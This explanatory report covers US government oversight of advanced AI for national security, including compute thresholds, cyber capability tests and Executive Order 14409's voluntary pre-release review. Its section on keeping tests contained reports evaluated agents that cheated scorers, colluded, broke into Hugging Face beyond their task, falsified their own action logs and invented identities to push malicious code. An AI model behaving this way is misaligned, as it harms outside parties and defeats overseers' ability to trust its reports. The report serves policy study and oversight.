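# Government oversight of advanced AI for national security: cyber testing, compute tracking, standards and regulation

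## The proposals and the terms they rest on

Since 2023, advisers to the US Congress have proposed ways for the government to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to protect national security. They worry that such systems could help someone break into computer networks or design a weapon, and that the government has few ways to know who is building these systems or what they can do. Jason Matheny made an early and compact set of proposals in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and had earlier worked on technology and security in the White House.

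Matheny listed eight actions for national security agencies. The first four contain five measures for overseeing AI:

- The Department of Homeland Security should make sure that its cybersecurity strategies and its red teams (staff who attack their own side's systems to find the weak points) follow developments in AI that affect cyber defence and cyber offence.
- The government should work with industry, allies and its own standards body to make international AI standards put privacy, security and safety first, so that surveillance states find the technology harder to misuse.
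- It should consider a regulatory framework for AI, informed by an evaluation of the risks and benefits to national security, civil liberties and competitiveness.
- It should identify the high-performance computing hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure. High-performance computing means many fast processors linked to work on one problem. Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health, and which governments single out for protection.
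- It should consider requirements for tracking where that hardware goes and what its owners use it for.

The remaining four actions were to collect more intelligence on AI developers in adversary states, to bring private-sector experts into government on short appointments, to write safety and security requirements into federal purchases of AI, and to spend more on biodefence.

Agencies were to "ensure" the cyber work and the standards, but only to "consider" regulation and tracking. Matheny did not specify a size threshold for the hardware to be tracked or name an agency to track it.

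Matheny put the last two measures in a single action. He argued that AI hardware is critical infrastructure that "can be stolen or subverted", and that the government should "consequently" consider tracking it. This argument supports tracking the hardware's location better than tracking its use. If thieves or smugglers might take the chips, the government has a reason to know where the chips are. But a lawful owner who trains a dangerous model has stolen nothing, and "subverted" most naturally describes an outsider tampering with the machine. Tracking use seems to need the further premise that some computations are dangerous whoever runs them. Matheny came close to supplying that premise in his next testimony, six weeks later, when he tied reporting to keeping advanced AI away from "bad actors" and did not mention critical infrastructure.

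Matheny also gave four reasons AI is hard for security agencies to deal with. Commercial companies drive its development, and they are often outside the government's national security arrangements. It advances faster than governments change policy or reorganise agencies. The expertise needed to assess it is concentrated in the private sector, which has rarely applied that expertise to national security. Finally, AI lacks the usual intelligence signatures, the outward signs that agencies use to tell a benign activity from a malicious one, an accident from intended misuse, or one culprit from another. For example, a data centre training a model to design medicines looks, from outside, much like one training a model to design pathogens.

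Hiring experts and making agreements with companies could ease the first three difficulties. The lack of signatures is harder to fix, and it probably explains much of the interest in hardware, which is physical and can be counted.

### How developers make a model, and where a government can look

The systems in question are AI models, which are large mathematical functions containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train a language model, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. A program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model predicts well enough to answer questions or write software. Developers usually then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results.

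Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted either in operations or in chips. The operations are arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training one takes far more compute than a single chip can supply, so developers use a cluster, a group of AI chips connected closely enough to work on one training run.

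When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the training. To run the model, a computer passes a user's request through the finished weights and produces an answer. Each answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training required, though serving millions of users takes a great many chips.

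Matheny's RAND colleague Jeff Alstott told a subcommittee of the same Senate committee on 19 September 2023 that oversight has to cover the hardware, the training and the release (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). A government can see different things at each point.

Hardware is the easiest to find, because it is expensive and few companies own much of it. At a June 2023 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the investor Shahin Farshchi put the cost of training the most advanced models at more than $100 million, and Representative Zoe Lofgren said that basically three companies had the necessary computing capacity. A government can therefore start looking for large clusters by asking a few firms, though it will learn little from their answers about what anyone is training.

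During training, the developer knows how much compute the run is using, and the owner of the cluster can at least estimate it. A law can require either of them to report the figure, which roughly indicates how capable the model may turn out to be but not what its makers intend. Once a working model exists, even a partial version saved during training, testers can try it on dangerous tasks and observe its abilities directly for the first time.

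How a developer releases a model determines what remains visible afterwards. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows the developer to record requests, refuse some of them and withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A government can test an open-weight model, as US testers did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, but it cannot recall the copies. Alstott believed that after publication "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped", so he placed nearly all of his checks earlier.

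### From ideas to thresholds

The move from Matheny's general list to specific duties took about six months. In Matheny's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 19 April, he proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. As examples of "large" he offered more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters. He also wanted the Defense Department's contracts with cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to require know-your-customer (KYC) checks: the provider would have to establish who a customer was before letting them train a large model. At the June hearing the figure for training runs was 10^26 operations. (A bit operation is a smaller unit than a FLOP, so the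 lower number need not mean a stricter rule.)

Alstott's September testimony proposed six actions, three of them directly about AI models. One would require owners of clusters that could train powerful AI, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, to report the clusters to the government, protect them against intrusion, and run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone doing a very large computation. Another would require developers of frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the companies handling the hardware, to guard the models against theft and leaks during and after training. The third would require an independent assessment of whether those models, or their spread, threatened national security.

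Alstott's threshold for clusters falls roughly where a cluster becomes able to reach his threshold for models within a year. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand such chips would then deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, Matheny's example in April, would need nearly eight years. A rule set at that size would have required reports on many clusters that had no realistic prospect of training a frontier model, but it would also have made it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by using several smaller clusters.

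Alstott said that 10^26 operations was several times more than any AI system had required up to then. The duties he proposed, to guard and assess models requiring that much computation, would therefore have bound no one at the time and were aimed at the next generation of models.

Alstott compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of private rocket launches before they take place. Developers would assess the risks before training began. Safety evaluations and red-team tests would follow at regular intervals during training, with a full review before release, and a model could be held back until its developer had fixed the problems. Alstott argued that this would save companies money, since faults cost less to repair when found early, and that it would not slow American innovation. He offered no estimate for either claim. The comparison with rockets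 is also weaker than it looks because, as Alstott said, the science of assessing AI for dangerous capabilities was still in its infancy. A launch reviewer can calculate where debris would fall, but in 2023 nobody could make an equivalent prediction about a model that did not yet exist.

Alstott also proposed a legal safe harbour in which companies and agencies could share information about safety and security problems. His remaining two proposals were know-your-customer (KYC) checks by firms that sell synthetic genes or the machines for making them, and screening of synthetic genetic material longer than a set length (he suggested 50 base pairs) for its potential to cause disease.

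At the June 2023 hearing, Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that regulators should treat AI as they treat software and regulate particular uses in particular sectors, rather than models as such. He added that openly published models let universities, charities and governments act as a counterweight to large companies. In response to the same line of questioning, Matheny said that with the largest models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so someone has to test the model itself. He suggested that federal contracts with cloud companies might be one of the best places to require such testing.

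The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Delangue was speaking mostly for the 200,000 models then on his platform, which were usually small and specialised, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered none of them. The positions do conflict over open-weight frontier models, because publishing the weights leads to both the benefits Delangue described and the irreversible spread Alstott feared.

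### The agencies

Five US government bodies recur in what follows.

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and helps to defend the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies and assists operators of critical infrastructure.
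- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and helps industry to write voluntary standards.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside NIST, makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs US export controls, including those on advanced chips.

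The government's AI testing is divided into classified and unclassified work. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. CAISSI is responsible for leading the unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

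CAISSI has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had its present name by late October 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as recently renamed. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order applies SI to whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), so readers cannot infer how capable a system is from the label "SI" in an official document of late 2026. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

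### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in US policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. It also contrasts the voluntary approach of Executive Order 14409 with the government's decision to make one company suspend access to a model.

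- 8 March 2023: Matheny proposes that the government consider tracking AI hardware and its use.
- 19 September 2023: Alstott proposes duties for clusters above 10,000 chips and models above 10^26 operations.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which leads to reporting duties for large training runs.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government review of models before release.
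- June 2026: The government uses an export order to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model.

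## Measuring what AI models can do in cyber attack and defence

Matheny's first measure, keeping the government's cyber strategies and red teams up to date with AI, depends on measuring what AI models can do. Three bodies outside the AI companies publish much of the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. CAISSI is its US counterpart, and published its results from the summer of 2026 under the name CAISI. METR is a nonprofit that estimates how long a task an AI model can finish on its own.

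### From a task to a score

An evaluator first chooses tasks. The easiest to run are puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately weak program and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. CAISI uses 285 hard ones, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI has a suite of 70 self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty. They cover web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A program can mark such puzzles automatically, but each one was designed to have a solution.

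Tests that use flaws in real software come closer to an attacker's work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain control of the machine. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, because the evaluator supplies them.

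Simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps into a whole attack. The Last Ones, an AISI range, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to find the rest of the route.

The evaluator then connects the model to a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. A model working this way is called an agent. The evaluator also sets a limit on each attempt, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISSI allowed about a million tokens for each contest puzzle, and AISI allows up to 100 million for an attempt at The Last Ones. Developers often switch off their misuse filters for government testers, who want to know the most a model can do.

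Scoring a puzzle is simple, since the flag is either right or wrong. ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 markers, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. On a range, the evaluator counts completed steps. Evaluators also have to check how the model got its result. When CAISI examined the records of an older 40-task test, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the answer online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI later looked for cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that all five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions.

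To relate the scores to human work, AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task. It timed experts on over a third of its suite and relied on their estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model cannot necessarily do everything an expert does in 16 minutes, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time.

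CAISI combines several tests into one figure with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, chosen so that the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two. On the published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about ten times in eleven. The method makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but it reduces several skills to one number.

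All of these scores describe a model working alone. A security agency also wants to know how much a model helps a person, which researchers call uplift, and a solo score is a poor guide to it. A model that always gets stuck halfway through an attack completes none, yet it may help a novice get past the step that would have stopped them. To measure uplift, an evaluator gives the same tasks to two randomly assigned groups, one with the model and one without. This takes a lot of people because small groups give imprecise estimates. If 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 30 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 58.

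### A score of 18 out of 40

Solo scores are also uncertain when the number of tasks is small. Suppose a government attaches consequences to a success rate of 50 per cent, and a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, or 45 per cent. If the tasks are a fair sample of a larger set, the model's true success rate on that set could be higher or lower than 45 per cent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true rate p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed score, where n is the number of tasks.

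With 18 successes in 40, the interval runs from about 31% to 60%. At the upper end, p is 0.60 and the permitted distance is 0.15, which is the distance between 0.60 and the observed 0.45. The 50% threshold lies well inside the interval, so the test cannot show whether the model has passed it. A model that solved 180 of 400 tasks would also score 45%, but its interval would run from 40.2% to 49.9%, just excluding 50%.

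Evaluators rarely have 400 hard tasks. AISI's suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. METR had the same shortage when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest problems. Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval for that model's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. This problem can affect any official threshold, including the classified one that the NSA applies under Executive Order 14409. A government could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what happens when a model's confidence interval includes the threshold.

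### Results from 2026

CAISSI published these scores in July 2026, in per cent, with margins of one standard error (a 95% interval extends about twice as far).

| Model | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | CTF-Archive, 285 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

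Mythos Preview clearly led on real flaws. GPT-5.5 led on puzzles, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 came last on both. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and AISI reached the same conclusion with its own 70 tasks.

The UK and US institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

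In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, where CAISSI had reported 21.4% earlier that month. The difference is nearly three times the standard error, so a change in the set-up is probably a better explanation than chance. Scores from different reports may not be comparable, even on the same test.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. An open-weight model completed it once, about three months later. If that lag held, keeping a dangerous model behind company filters would give defenders a few months before anyone could download something similar. AISI cautions that its measurements of the lag do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

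AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and much stronger protections than The Last Ones. AISI did not plant an attack path in it. The models started with a connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

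GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). At that price, money would hardly limit an attacker who had the model without its filters. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, but it only accounts for chance variation between runs on this one network. One run on each of twelve networks would be stronger evidence about companies in general.

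Progress over time is easier to see than the level of capability at any moment. In February 2026 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. METR, which tests mostly software engineering, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models could by then complete half of METR's new, harder tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours.

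### Scores that are too low or too high

A tight token limit lowers models' scores. AISI caps its task suite at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and says that the cap understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and all six on every attempt once it was removed. AISI found that performance on its cyber ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

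Test results also depend on the evaluator's effort. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on some mathematics tests when CAISSI did not use the developer's recommended prompt. An evaluator with a few weeks and a standard set of tools may miss similar gains in cyber tests, while an attacker can spend months looking for them. Results may also change between versions of a model. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

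Tests also become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so the results don't show where it would fail. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), described tests meant to last for years as "saturated in months".

However, a range without human defenders can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but nobody watched the alerts or responded. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In a real company, an intruder active for 15 hours would have to avoid being noticed.

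In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a testing company that works with AI developers and governments, gave the model 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Zero Energy therefore seems to have tested the skills that had improved most and put less weight on evasion, which had barely improved.

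Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets (those with thorough protections). The model did break into Zero Energy, which AISI called hardened, so the two evaluators probably meant different things by the word. The difference matters because company policies rely on the term. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy looks like a partial example of such an attack, but without a definition of "hardened" it is not enough to determine whether Astra reached the Critical level.

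Evaluators have measured defence much less than attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes contests in which each agent has to protect its own systems while attacking others. Simulated tests give only limited understanding of real work, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Partly for that reason, the British government has begun to try frontier models in the real defence of public bodies. Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a high score on that skill does not show which side will benefit. That depends on whether defenders repair the flaws before attackers use them.

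### Software flaws outside the laboratory

The number of recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026. One public count had reached 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The security company VulnCheck, whose own count had just passed 100,000, attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Most of these flaws are old mistakes that nobody had noticed, so the increase does not mean that software has become worse.

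VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws and that this share has stayed stable. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reported a share of about 1 per cent in July for flaws that AI discovered. These low shares offer limited reassurance, because if the total number of flaws doubles and the share holds, the number exploited doubles too.

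Other counts show a smaller rise. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Additions to it rose by 37 per cent while published flaws rose by 105 per cent, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. That is about two-thirds more per month. The counts use different definitions and miss undetected attacks, but they all suggest that attackers are using more flaws than before, and still far fewer than researchers are finding.

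Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published patches and work out how to attack machines that have not installed them. If so, the speed of repair matters more than the number of flaws discovered, and repair is slow. Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses AI to look for flaws in widely used software. A VulnCheck review of its public ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the rest may have been reported recently or may turn out to be harmless, but a government count of the flaws AI finds would not show how many remain unfixed.

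### Keeping the tests contained

In July 2026, a cyber test run by OpenAI caused a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models write exploits, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, in which they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

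Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced it to an attempt to cheat. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were most focused on defeating.

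The investigators found that some agents had also falsified the record of their own actions, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The cases they saw were small trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Evaluators rely on transcripts to catch cheating, so even a few false entries weaken the evidence behind a score.

The investigators' account of what the agents did is fairly strong because they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But they spent only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, so the report cannot show how easily the same accident might happen at another company or a government laboratory.

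AISI, a government laboratory, had a similar accident within weeks. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 of 122 runs in which agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm. The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to match what a human attacker would have.

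AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An agent that cannot download a tool or look something up may perform worse than the same model would if an attacker were using it, so evaluators who restrict access will need to estimate how much the restrictions lower its score.

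## Government review of models before release

A government can prevent the dangers its tests reveal only if it can test a model before release. In the United States, early access has depended mostly on developers' consent. When CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. CPO Magazine reports that CAISI later made similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026, NIST announced that a task force from several agencies would evaluate models before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

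Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept the review voluntary but gave the leading role to the NSA. The agencies in charge must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, but do not need its agreement.

### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the review. The procedure has four steps.

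1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the designation.
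3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and permitted use.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that will get the model early.

Under the order, early access for partners is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or power company, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before everyone else gets access.

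Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order does not specify how long partners should have the model before the public does, so a developer that followed every step might wait considerably longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public.

The order also does not specify who decides whether a particular model has passed the threshold. It assigns the director of the NSA to determine the threshold, and the law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as giving the director the final decision on designation too. That seems the most natural reading, since the order names nobody else.

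Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 should be read as authorising a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing AI models, so an agency cannot cite section 3 as authority to block a release. But section 3(c) does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue based on section 3(c) alone and would have to argue that the agency had broken some other law.

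### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director and any companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws so they don't interfere with each other, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. This is a sensible use of effort, given the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

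The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already collecting and ranking flaws. The White House did not name the participating companies, publish their terms or identify a legal basis, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of the legal risks of sharing information about flaws. The protections expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. At the launch of GOLD EAGLE, when they were due to expire on 30 September 2026, a senior official acknowledged that without another renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". A bill that the Senate passed in August would have extended them only to 11 December, and the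 House's competing funding bill did not extend them. Repairing a flaw may take months, so a company deciding whether to report one has reason to worry about protections that Congress renews for a few weeks at a time.

Another risk, according to Ropes & Gray, is that someone suing a participant could obtain the information the participant had shared. Funding for the clearinghouse was also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the department's 2027 budget.

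### From a cancelled signing to a finished framework

In May, CNN's sources described a draft of the order that already contained a voluntary review and a Treasury clearinghouse, and reported a push for a shorter review period of around 14 days, according to New Kerala (2026). The administration then withdrew a version of the order when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Trump signed the final text a few weeks later.

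The government began choosing trusted partners before it had finished any rules for doing so. In June, it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, at first only for organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way at the government's request, and officials approved the customers one by one, as 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The government did not publish the partners' names or explain how it had chosen them. In July, Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

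On 3 August a White House official said the framework for voluntary reviews was complete but would not describe it, telling reporters that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

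Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- It excludes open-weight models, and says that nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
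- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to their public form.

Leaving out open-weight models is the most questionable of these choices. Published weights can't be recalled, so a review before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. The exclusion is easier to defend if open-weight models stay a few months behind the best closed ones, because the government would then already have reviewed a closed model with similar abilities. But it still would not know how the open-weight model itself behaved, or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The British and American institutes showed that such a review is possible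 when they tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights.

Limiting the framework to state-of-the-art models could also cause problems if officials take the phrase to mean the best models available at the time. A model that would have qualified in August might then not qualify a year later, although it could do just as much damage. A fixed threshold for cyber capability, which the executive order seems to call for, would avoid this problem.

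Asking for nearly finished models lets testers examine the safeguards that customers will encounter. But it leaves little time to correct a serious fault, and it misses models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, and a review that starts when a company prepares a release could easily come too late to prevent a similar accident. To close this gap, the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, has proposed requiring developers to disclose any system that reaches a capability level based on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.

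### The attempt to get the framework published

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting, asking what standards it used to evaluate models. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the participants, the terms, and the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It said it did not want the classified benchmark or threshold. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the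 agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

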